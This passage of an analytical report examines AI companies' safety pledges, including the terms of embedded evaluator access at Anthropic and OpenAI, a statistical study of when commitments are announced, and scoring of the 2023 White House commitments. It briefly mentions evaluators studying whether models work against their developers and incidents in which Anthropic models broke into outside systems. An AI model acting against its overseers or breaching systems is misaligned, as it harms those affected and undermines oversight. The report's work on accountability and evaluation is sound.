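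Anthropic's 33 days and OpenAI's 65 are not directly comparable, because the 33 days run to the start of METR's work and the 65 only to a list of names. Anthropic took six days to provide names, and OpenAI's delay in providing employee-like access had no end date yet.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. At the time of the announcement, the companies were still working out many of the details.

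On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't seem to meet that condition, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR's 33 days is therefore the appropriate figure for anyone who requires independence in the letter's sense.

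OpenAI gave some updates during the delay. It published its principles for outside assessors after ten days, and announced in October that it was finalising contracts and would give details "in the coming weeks". It kept that smaller promise. A forecaster who read the October announcement had good reason to expect the assessors' names before the end of the year, but no reason to expect employee-like access.

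### What the evaluators received

According to Anthropic's post on Accenture, embedded evaluators should be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about them, talk directly to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments.

Reuters describes three tiers of outside evaluators at Anthropic. Those in the first carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without permission, but Anthropic can demand redactions, which they may dispute in public. The third tier, which so far includes only METR, has similar publication rights and much wider access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. Anthropic described all its partnerships other than METR's as early and more limited, so SecureBio, the first evaluator it named, didn't yet have the access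 that the pledge described.

The next table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of OpenAI's assessors. It draws on Reuters, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and the agreements that Zvi quotes.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What may they see? | Internal tools and systems, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Models, data and records selected for each project |
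| Can they read internal messages? | Not specified | No access to Slack |
| Which employees may speak? | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues who work on alignment risks | Mostly approved employees, and only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to staff |
| What can the company redact? | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
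| Can the company block a finding? | No | Apollo: not because it is unfavourable. Transluce: nothing public about internal-only models |
| How long does it last? | No end date announced | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 |

Apollo's terms for staff interviews restrict what it can publish from them. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish that on the engineer's word. It has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement confirming it, or establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. But readers would learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, not whether it was trivial.

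This rule has a reasonable purpose, since engineers can be wrong and an assessor shouldn't publish gossip as fact. The approval list is harder to defend. According to NPR, if an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would especially discourage employees with serious complaints about the company.

### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

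The projects are sensible. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has already happened in internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice it. METR will search the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. Transluce will judge the quality of those tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

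Critics object that these are separate jobs with separate permissions, but Altman promised a general view of the company. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is narrower. METR had only a preliminary agreement for a second project, on monitoring. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Zvi thinks it looks like ordinary contract work, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

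Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." Mikita Balesni, dismissed at the same time, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why those talks were necessary when Altman had already promised much more.

In its defence, OpenAI says assessors get the access each question requires. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described it as deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use. According to ITPro, this can include source code, training data and monitoring systems.

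OpenAI's other argument, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, is fair. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standard exists for what evaluators should see or how they should report. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that could eventually settle these questions. The table omits his proposal because it did not give any evaluator access.

The lack of norms doesn't excuse the gap between OpenAI's pledge and its agreements, though. "Employee-like access" was OpenAI's own phrase, and assessors who can't use Slack or talk freely to staff don't have access much like an employee's. OpenAI can reasonably argue that its assessors can do valuable work, but its case that it has done what Altman promised is weak.

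### The October dismissals

OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and a third employee about a month before it announced the agreements. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated "our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

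Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account and repeated that it was committed to embedding external assessors.

Both accounts may be true. If the employees gave evaluators information that company policy protected, OpenAI could have dismissed them for a genuine breach, and the employees could also be right that they lost their jobs because of their contact with evaluators. Outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators needed the information, or whether OpenAI would have treated a similar breach in another department the same way. Until someone establishes these facts, a record-keeper should log both accounts and not code the dismissals as retaliation.

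Either way, the dismissals probably make interviews less useful. An approved employee now has to guess which answers are safe, and may give only answers that OpenAI has already cleared.

### What METR could publish in November

METR's assessment of 5 November is the most detailed example so far of what an evaluator can learn from inside a company. METR worked on it for 11 weeks, using internal data and staff interviews. The assessment is separate from the embedding programme and began before it.

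Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but with a lot of uncertainty.

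Outsiders could hardly have made these estimates from public data, because the newest models were unreleased. METR used Anthropic's own index of test results and estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times, compared with 1.7 in a document Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5. The figures differ mainly because METR included the unreleased models. They are statistically consistent, since METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

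The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because making an employee faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

A second METR report, published the same day, is perhaps a better argument for access, because nobody could have reached its finding using only the public version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR compared that version with the private one and other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

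But readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information and did so heavily. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had seen no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and readers have little information about why. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

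Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a good one, since faster progress elsewhere would worsen the danger METR was measuring. But both reasons apply to much the same material, so an outsider can't tell whether a given redaction protects the public or Anthropic's lead.

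The report might have been more open under the October terms, since much of the evidence about what speeds up research doesn't obviously fit the categories that Anthropic may now redact. However, CNA introduces those categories with "such as", so Anthropic may be able to redact other kinds of evidence too. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator should show whether the categories are narrow in practice. They are not if Anthropic again removes most of the key evidence.

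McCandlish also wrote that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the coding rules, "plan to" is an intention, so the statement gets a flagged row.

### Too few evaluators

METR appears in ten of the 16 table rows that name a recipient. By November 2026 it was working inside Anthropic and preparing to assess OpenAI's largest training run. According to Tom's Guide, it was investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems. METR also tests individual models before or around their release.

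Finding enough qualified evaluators is a problem. Anthropic took a team of six, and Apollo's team at OpenAI is the same size. If each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord took a team that size, they would need 36 people who understand advanced models well enough to find what the developer missed. By comparison, METR had a staff of 20 in March 2024, according to TIME, though it has surely grown since.

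Even six evaluators may be too few for one company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its programme to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks, and Krell replies that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Employee-level access also means receiving as many documents as an employee does, so six people would spend much of their time keeping up. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive and hoped other companies would copy the arrangement.

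More money could pay for more evaluators, but the source of the money affects their independence. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it access and let it use their models for free. Even so, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Accenture has far more people and money, but Anthropic pays it directly. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund, which would keep an evaluator's income from depending on the company it assesses.

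In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute tried to add testing capacity by authorising Scale AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, to test models on its behalf. This made testing available to more companies, but they could choose whether to share the results with the institute and so could withhold bad ones.

Hiring more staff won't solve every problem, because the tests are unreliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that results often reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said the tests become less accurate when researchers evaluate groups of agents instead of single models. Companies increasingly use such groups, so evaluators may need more staff just to learn as much as they did before.

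The shortage could become visible soon, because all six signatories of the Accord are due to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have already taken up much of the best-known specialist groups' time, so the other four will probably have to hire consultancies or accounting firms, many of which already do business with them.

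## Measuring the rate and finding what sets the timing

Several of the Accord's signatories may announce their auditors in the same week because they share a deadline at the end of December. A forecaster who knew only the yearly average would not expect that. The average is still the place to start, because it is the baseline for judging whether announcements are clustered.

The table below counts new promises by half-year. It includes the joint pledges in the default count, the first version of each safety framework but no revisions, and promises to let outsiders test models but not the testing itself. The exact framework dates come from Zhu. The table omits the New Delhi promises of February 2026 because it isn't clear which companies made them, and the four late Seoul signatures because they have no dates. Each signatory of a joint pledge counts as one company-event, including the few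 in two 2024 pledges who don't develop AI.

| Half-year | Joint pledges | First frameworks | Testing promises | All announcements | Company-events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| July–December 2023 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 26 |
| January–June 2024 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 38 |
| July–December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| January–June 2025 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| July–December 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
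| January–June 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| July–4 December 2026 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 4 | 24 | 92 |

The rate is λ = n/T, the number of events divided by the length of the period. The period from 1 January 2023 to 4 December 2026 is 1,434 days, or 3.93 years, so the rates are 6.1 announcements and 23.4 company-events a year. These figures, like the other calculations below, are this report's own arithmetic.

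The second rate is almost four times the first. Announcements peaked in early 2025, when seven companies published frameworks, but company-events peaked in early 2024, because the Munich and Seoul texts together had 36 signatures.

Neither average describes any actual period well. Up to 17 February 2025, companies made 21 announcements, or 9.8 a year. In the next 655 days they made three, or 1.7 a year. Choosing the dividing date after looking at the data exaggerates the drop, but it is still large enough to matter for forecasting. A forecaster who applied the overall average to the year from July 2025 would have expected about six announcements, but there were none.

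### Are the announcements clustered?

If announcements happened independently at a constant rate, the number in each half-year would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. We can show this by dividing a half-year into m very short slices, each with a small probability p of containing one announcement. The number of announcements then has mean mp and variance mp(1 − p). As the slices get shorter, p approaches zero, so the variance approaches the mean. A ratio of variance to mean well above 1 is therefore a sign of clustering.

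The eight half-yearly counts of announcements are 1, 5, 4, 4, 7, 0, 0 and 3, and their mean is 3. The squared differences from the mean add up to 44. Dividing by seven (one less than the number of half-years) gives a variance of 6.3, which is 2.1 times the mean.

With only eight counts, a ratio above 1 could be due to chance. Dividing the same 44 by the mean gives 14.7. Under a chi-squared distribution with seven degrees of freedom, a constant rate would produce a value at least that large about 4% of the time. Starting the half-years in April instead of January gives a ratio of 2.4, so the result doesn't depend on the January start.

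The result depends on whether one doubtful row is included. Adding the New Delhi promises lowers the ratio to 1.8 and raises the probability to about 9%. Counting the seven frameworks of February 2025 as one event, because they all responded to the same deadline, has almost the same effect. The evidence for clustering is suggestive but not conclusive, because it depends on how these events are coded.

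Company-events look far more clustered, with a ratio of 16, mostly because each joint pledge adds many signatures at once. Even if joint pledges came at a constant rate, announcements of the sizes in this record would give an expected ratio of about 10 (the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes, or 950/92). Comparing 16 with 1 would therefore greatly overstate how unusual the timing was.

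The gaps between announcements give a second test. At a constant rate, the chance that a gap lasts longer than t days is e^(−λt), and the average gap here would be 60 days. Two or three of the 23 gaps should then last a week or less, but nine did. Two announcements are dated only by month, so this calculation puts them on the 15th. The longest gap, from Nvidia's framework on 17 February 2025 to the pledges of 12 September 2026, lasted 572 days. At a constant rate, the chance that any of the 23 gaps would be that long is about one in 600. If New Delhi is included in the record, the longest gap shrinks to 367 days and the chance rises to about 4%.

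From July 2023 to December 2024, the half-yearly counts of commitments were five, four and four, which is more even than chance would usually produce. Nearly all the evidence of clustering comes from two weeks in February 2025, when developers made many commitments, and the period without any that followed.

### A model in which promises lead to more promises

Clustering can arise because something outside the companies, such as a summit, pushes them all at once. It can also arise because one company's promise makes the next one more likely. Statisticians describe the second process with a self-exciting model, also called a Hawkes process, which seismologists use for earthquakes and their aftershocks:

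λ(t) = μ + Σ α·exp(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the rate of announcements at time t, and μ is the background rate of announcements not prompted by earlier ones. The sum runs over all earlier announcements, made at times tᵢ. Each one raises the rate by α, and the increase fades at a speed set by β. The ratio α/β is the average number of further announcements that each one directly prompts.

If μ = 0.01 a day, α = 0.02 and β = 0.05, companies announce a commitment about every 100 days when there have been no recent announcements. Right after an announcement, the rate triples to 0.03 a day. Half of the increase is gone after two weeks and almost all of it after two months. Each announcement leads to 0.4 others on average, so the long-run rate is μ/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.0167 a day. Over 1,434 days, that gives about 24 announcements, which matches the record.

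Many other settings fit the total just as well. With μ = 0.005 and α/β = 0.7, the long-run rate is the same, but 70% of announcements are responses to earlier ones instead of 40%. A statistician would have to choose between these settings using the short gaps, and there are only nine.

Six of the nine short gaps fall in February 2025. A fitted model would treat Meta's framework of 3 February as a partial cause of G42's three days later, when both companies were meeting a deadline set the previous May. Google DeepMind published its first framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, so the summit more likely explains that gap. Anthropic's first policy came a week after the White House's second round of commitments in September 2023, with no known connection. Altman's reply to Anthropic on 12 September 2026 is the only clear case of one promise leading to another within a week,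 and one case is not enough to estimate the model's three parameters.

Even the simple rate is uncertain. If the 24 announcements were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 3.9 to 9.1 a year. They probably weren't independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### Summits and government deadlines

On a first count, summits appear to be a strong trigger for announcements. Four have taken place, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. One date for each summit, plus the 14 days on either side, gives 116 days, or 8% of the period. Ten of the 24 announcements, or 42%, fall on those days, about five times as many as we would expect if announcements were spread evenly.

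But two of the ten are the Bletchley and Seoul texts, which could hardly have appeared at any other time. Without them, eight of 22 announcements remain, or 36%. Seven of those eight are the frameworks of February 2025. Without those as well, one of 15 remains, or 7%, slightly less than the share of days in the windows. Summits therefore seem to produce the texts that governments arrange for them and the documents that companies have already promised, but there is no sign that they prompt other new promises.

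The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also supports the February burst seen in Zhu's dates. Its November update found that over half of the 12 or more companies with frameworks had announced them in 2025. This wording suggests that 12 is the number of companies that had a framework, not how many published or updated one that year.

Governments have influenced timing well beyond the summits. A government or conference was involved in ten of the 24 announcements, and a government-backed deadline covered another seven, the frameworks of February 2025. Companies chose the timing more freely for the remaining seven, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's first frameworks and their pledges of September 2026. Official calendars are therefore probably a better first source than company blogs for predicting the next commitment.

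But the summits have changed. At New Delhi, American officials promoted AI exports and "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Companies have little reason to make safety commitments at a summit with that agenda, so the record from 2023 to 2025 is a poor guide to the next summit.

### Laws, rivals, staff and new models

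If the threat of a law prompted promises, some should have appeared before or around the big state laws. California approved its framework law on 29 September 2025, in the middle of the 572-day gap. Illinois followed in July 2026, more than two months before the next new promise. These laws did affect the timing of compliance documents. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in 2026 it reduced this to at least every twelve months. The changelog entry, quoted by Zhu, refers to aligning "with regulatory obligations".

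Altman's same-day pledge, which Zvi describes as a response to Anthropic's, is one very good example of rivalry setting the timing. Earlier imitation was much slower, with OpenAI publishing its first framework 90 days after Anthropic's and Google DeepMind 241 days after. Companies might now copy each other faster, but a quick public post is also much easier to produce than a framework, so the three delays aren't directly comparable.

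Incidents are in one respect better evidence than summits, because companies don't time their own security breaches to coincide with pledges. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, and three new announcements followed within 70 days. That is a striking change from the previous 17 months, which had none, but less striking when compared with the overall average. At the average rate, 1.2 announcements would be expected in 70 days, and three or more would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

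Staff pressure is harder to place in the sequence of events. The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" has nearly the same title as Amodei's essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which suggests a connection but doesn't show which influenced the other. A coder can't place the letter without its date. The complaints by OpenAI's dismissed researchers came in the autumn, so they can't have prompted the September pledge, although they may have affected how OpenAI presented the agreements that followed.

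A 14-day window is almost useless for testing whether model launches affect the timing of promises, because launches are so frequent. If large developers together launched one major model a month at random times, 1 − e^(−29/30), or 62%, of days would fall within two weeks of a launch. Most promises would then fall near a launch even if launches had no effect. A better test is whether a company makes the promise in the launch announcement itself, as Anthropic did with its sabotage reports for models after Claude Opus 4.5.

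The same problem affects revisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has learned something or weakened a promise, especially when it changes its framework close to a high-stakes release. A revision made a week before a launch could be an overdue update or a change meant to let the launch go ahead.

### July to December 2026

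Several of these pressures overlapped in the second half of 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach |
| July | Demis Hassabis proposes an industry standards body |
| 4 August | OpenAI reports incidents in tests by two outside partners |
| 26 August | METR publishes its report on the breach |
| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI pledge access for embedded evaluators |
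| 15 September | Politico reports that OpenAI backs a bill to require embedded evaluators |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord |
| October | California serves OpenAI with an investigative subpoena |
| 16 November | OpenAI names its assessors; California sues OpenAI |
| 3 December | The White House and the six companies set milestones |
| Date to be established | Staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" |

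The order of events is most useful for ruling out causes. California's suit can't have caused the September pledges, which came two months earlier. It probably didn't cause the November agreements either. ITPro reports that OpenAI announced them after the suit, but NPR dates the announcement to Monday 16 November, and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state filed that same day. Transluce dated its own page three days earlier, and the negotiations over access that Mikita Balesni recalled took place in October.

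Legal pressure as a whole is harder to rule out. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in October, so OpenAI knew about the investigation while it was finalising the agreements. It might have hurried them or improved their terms to try to avoid a suit, and public dates can't show whether it did.

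The same problem affects the Accord. It came after the pledges but could still have been a cause, because companies can act on events they expect. If the White House was already discussing a joint text with them in early September, Anthropic may have wanted to announce its own, more demanding version first. Nothing public shows that this happened, but ruling it out would require knowing when those discussions began.

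By contrast, ITPro overstates the evidence when it describes OpenAI as admitting that political pressure forced it to act. In the sentence ITPro quotes, OpenAI wrote only that the assessments "also support our commitments" under the Accord. Companies often link new work to old promises, and such a link alone doesn't establish why they did the work.

Some talks that seemed to result from the September alarm had started before it. In mid-September, CNN reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body. Rubio-Licht (2026) notes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that these talks were already under way and that Hassabis's July essay had prompted them. A record based only on the date of the news report would have dated the start of the talks too late.

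The breach remains the most plausible starting point for the pledges. It came first and gave people an obvious reason to demand outside checks, and NPR reports that Altman made his promise after both the breach and Anthropic's announcement. But the breach was at OpenAI and Anthropic made the first pledge, so OpenAI's embarrassment can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic may have feared similar incidents, seen a chance to lead, or already been planning the step, since METR had begun studying its internal data in mid-August. One sequence of events isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, or to show whether the pledges would have come without the breach.

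The suit might also make future promises rarer or vaguer. According to the Associated Press, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, which would be a small sum for OpenAI unless the violations number in the millions. It also wants the profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order changing how OpenAI works. A cautious lawyer could respond by replacing "will" with "aim to" in future commitments. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, and no court has ruled on the claims.

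### Do companies make promises to prevent laws?

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) offers an economic theory of why firms restrain themselves before a law makes them. In this theory, lobbying for a law takes consumers time and money, so firms can prevent one by restraining themselves enough that lobbying is no longer worthwhile.

In a simplified version, consumers campaign for a law if G(v) > c, where v is the amount of voluntary restraint, G(v) is what consumers would still gain from a law, and c is the cost of organising to get one. More restraint lowers G(v), so firms increase v only until G(v) = c. If campaigning becomes cheaper or the public becomes angrier, firms have to offer more restraint. The result can leave everyone better off than a law would, because nobody pays for the political fight. Maxwell and colleagues set out the conditions under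 which that holds.

They tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals, using rising membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Firms reduced their releases more where membership grew. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, argues that an industry can forestall regulation by showing legislators that it can police itself.

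September 2026 fits this theory fairly well. Public alarm had risen sharply, and Congress was considering rules for frontier AI, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) notes. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was weighing whether to make the Accord binding. Companies that expected a law had good reason to show that they could act safely without one.

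OpenAI's support for the House bill, the FRONTIER Act, fits less well with the theory that companies make commitments to prevent laws. Rubio-Licht's report describes the bill as requiring frontier laboratories to embed outside evaluators, which is close to what Altman had promised three days earlier. A company that made the promise to prevent a law wouldn't normally then support that law. It might if it had already decided to accept outside evaluators and wanted its rivals to have to accept them too, or if it expected a stricter law otherwise. Both are possible, but with enough such explanations the theory would fit any behaviour.

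The long gap is a bigger problem for the theory, which predicts more restraint as the threat of legislation grows. State laws advanced in 2025 and 2026, but companies made no new promises in this record between February 2025 and September 2026. This may be partly because California's law mostly required frameworks the large developers already had, so another promise would not have changed much. Companies may also have focused on lobbying instead. Free-riding is another likely reason. If one company's restraint prevents a law, all its rivals benefit without restraining themselves, so each company would rather wait for another to act. Joint pledges reduce that problem because everyone signs at once.

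*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) offers a rival to the first theory, which Lyon also worked on. In this model, voluntary agreements between a government and firms may be weak tools that the government uses when political opposition rules out something stronger. Firms get a little help and good publicity for meeting certain goals. The Accord looks a lot like such an agreement, with its White House ceremony and no penalties. Duball also describes the United States as sticking to self-regulation.

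Under the pre-emption theory, companies make pledges because a law is likely, while under Lyon's account they make them because a law is unlikely. A fair test would compare companies facing different levels of threat of legislation, as the study of chemicals could do. That comparison isn't possible for AI, because the same few American companies face the same Congress at the same time. The pre-emption theory explains the individual pledges of September 2026 better than it explains the timing of the whole record, and Lyon's account fits the Accord better.

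### What happened in the quiet periods

A list of announcements omits months in which nothing happened, so it can make companies look more active than they were. For example, the 23 gaps between announcements average 52 days, but the full period has one announcement per 60 days. The average gap leaves out the months before the first announcement and the 66 days since the latest one, the Accord. Dividing the number of announcements by the total number of days (n/T) avoids this error because T includes every day in the period.

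The time since the last entry also varies by company. Amazon's last entry is its framework of 9 February 2025, so by 4 December 2026 it had gone 663 days without a new one. A table with a row for each company and a column for each half-year would show these gaps, as long as unchecked cells are left blank.

By Zhu's dates, 17 of the 19 framework revisions fell within the 572 days without a new announcement, including one by Google DeepMind in April 2026 and three by xAI that the earlier table of frameworks left out. Outside reviews of companies' safety work also continued. OpenAI described its approach to outside testing in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) and shared lessons from it in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), though neither document seems to promise new access to a named outsider.

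Some of the revisions also contained new promises. In the version pairs that Zhu traced, companies added 151 commitments during those 572 days, 57 of them in Meta's April 2026 revision. Not all were voluntary, and companies also weakened, removed or moved 183 commitments in the same revisions. Companies were still making promises in the empty half-years but had mostly stopped announcing them separately, and a count based on announcements misses promises added in a revised document.

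## Checking which commitments were kept, weakened or dropped

To check whether a company kept a promise, somebody has to decide what would count as keeping it and then search for evidence. Researchers have made three large attempts. One scored what companies had visibly done about the 2023 White House commitments, another scored the wording of safety frameworks, and a third graded safety practice as a whole. The results look very different, mostly because the researchers measured different things.

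### How eight promises became 30 questions

Wang and colleagues took each of their 30 yes-or-no questions from a passage of the White House text and wrote down what would count as a yes. They scored each of the 16 signatories on evidence the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count, so a company could raise its score by publishing more.

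The question on insider threats shows how the scoring works. The companies had promised to protect their unreleased models from theft, including by "establishing a robust insider threat detection program" consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. A company gets the point if it runs such a programme for its models or AI services. Anthropic gets it because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that it has an insider risk programme. OpenAI gets zero, with the note "No evidence found." Microsoft also gets zero, because it describes no such programme for its Phi models or AI services.

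The companies promised a robust programme, but the study measures only whether they have a programme at all, since outsiders could hardly judge its quality. Anthropic's point also depends on the company's own description of itself. The study measures only actions that companies have written about.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). Apple's score is low partly because it signed only 158 days before the cut-off, while every other company had more than 15 months.

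The average is 52% in the published abstract by Wang and colleagues and 53% in a longer version of the paper. The published figure is better to cite, though the difference is too small to matter. The gap is larger for the security of model weights, where the average is 17% in both abstracts but 22.9% in the results. Palantir accounts for the whole gap, because it has all three points in the detailed grid but is listed in the text among 11 companies with none. Without those three points, the companies earned 8 of a possible 48, or 17%.

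| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by staff and outside experts | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

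The highest score in the table, for marking AI-generated sound and images, is the least informative. Eight of the 16 companies got full credit by default because they didn't make flagship models that produce such content. Leaving out those 32 automatic points would lower the overall average to about 49%.

### What a zero or a one can hide

A company can get a zero because it did nothing or because it didn't disclose what it did. The researchers found no relevant evidence for ten of Adobe's 19 zeros. For the other nine, they judged what Adobe had done to be insufficient or unclear. If Adobe had kept all ten commitments for which they found no evidence, its score would rise from 37% to 70%. Nvidia and IBM are even clearer examples, since both sell customers services related to insider threats but got a zero for insider threats because they don't clearly disclose using those services on their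 own models.

Wang and colleagues accept that most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence. They argue that judging companies on public evidence is still fair, because the commitments were prominent public promises and the companies claim to support transparency. They also think companies could usually disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security. Companies have a better excuse for secrecy about weight security than about anything else, but even there at least one company met each of the three criteria.

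That is a good reason to use the scores to press companies for more disclosure, but it doesn't justify reading 52% as the share of promises kept. A record of fulfilment should list "no evidence" separately from "not done", because a company can fix the first by publishing a web page.

A score of one can also mislead. All 16 companies earned a point for reporting what their models can do, which companies do anyway to sell them. All 16 earned another for joining a forum on safety standards, because all had joined the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

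A score of one also doesn't show how well a company did the work. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week, and that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI still earned full marks for testing. Two of its three points came from tests of a later model, o1, but a search of published documents could easily have missed a similar rush before that launch.

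Careful checkers can also disagree about the same programme. Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer in 2024 that OpenAI's programme of rewards for reporting flaws excluded problems with its models. Wang's team credited OpenAI with including them, but cited a source from 2023, so a policy change after his statement doesn't explain the difference. Someone has to reread the programme's rules before using either answer.

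Companies have sometimes defended themselves with looser standards than the researchers used. Meta counted publishing its models' abilities and limits as sharing information, whereas the researchers wanted evidence that it had shared something not already public. Critics also complained that Meta didn't test whether its models could copy themselves. Meta told Transformer that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be considered a precursor. That is a reasonable argument about risk, but the pledge specifically asked companies to pay attention to self-copying.

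The study ends by recommending that commitments specify a goal and what evidence would show that a company had reached it. It also recommends that commitments fit the company, since a promise to guard model weights means little from a firm that largely doesn't develop models. Finally, it recommends that the public be able to verify them, for instance through a report six months later on what each company did and what it changed because of the promise. Public verification would help most, because it is the only recommendation that helps separate the effect of a promise from what companies would have done anyway. The White House Accord of 2026 follows little of this advice, since all six companies signed the same text and none promised to publish its auditor's findings.

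### Scoring the wording of safety frameworks

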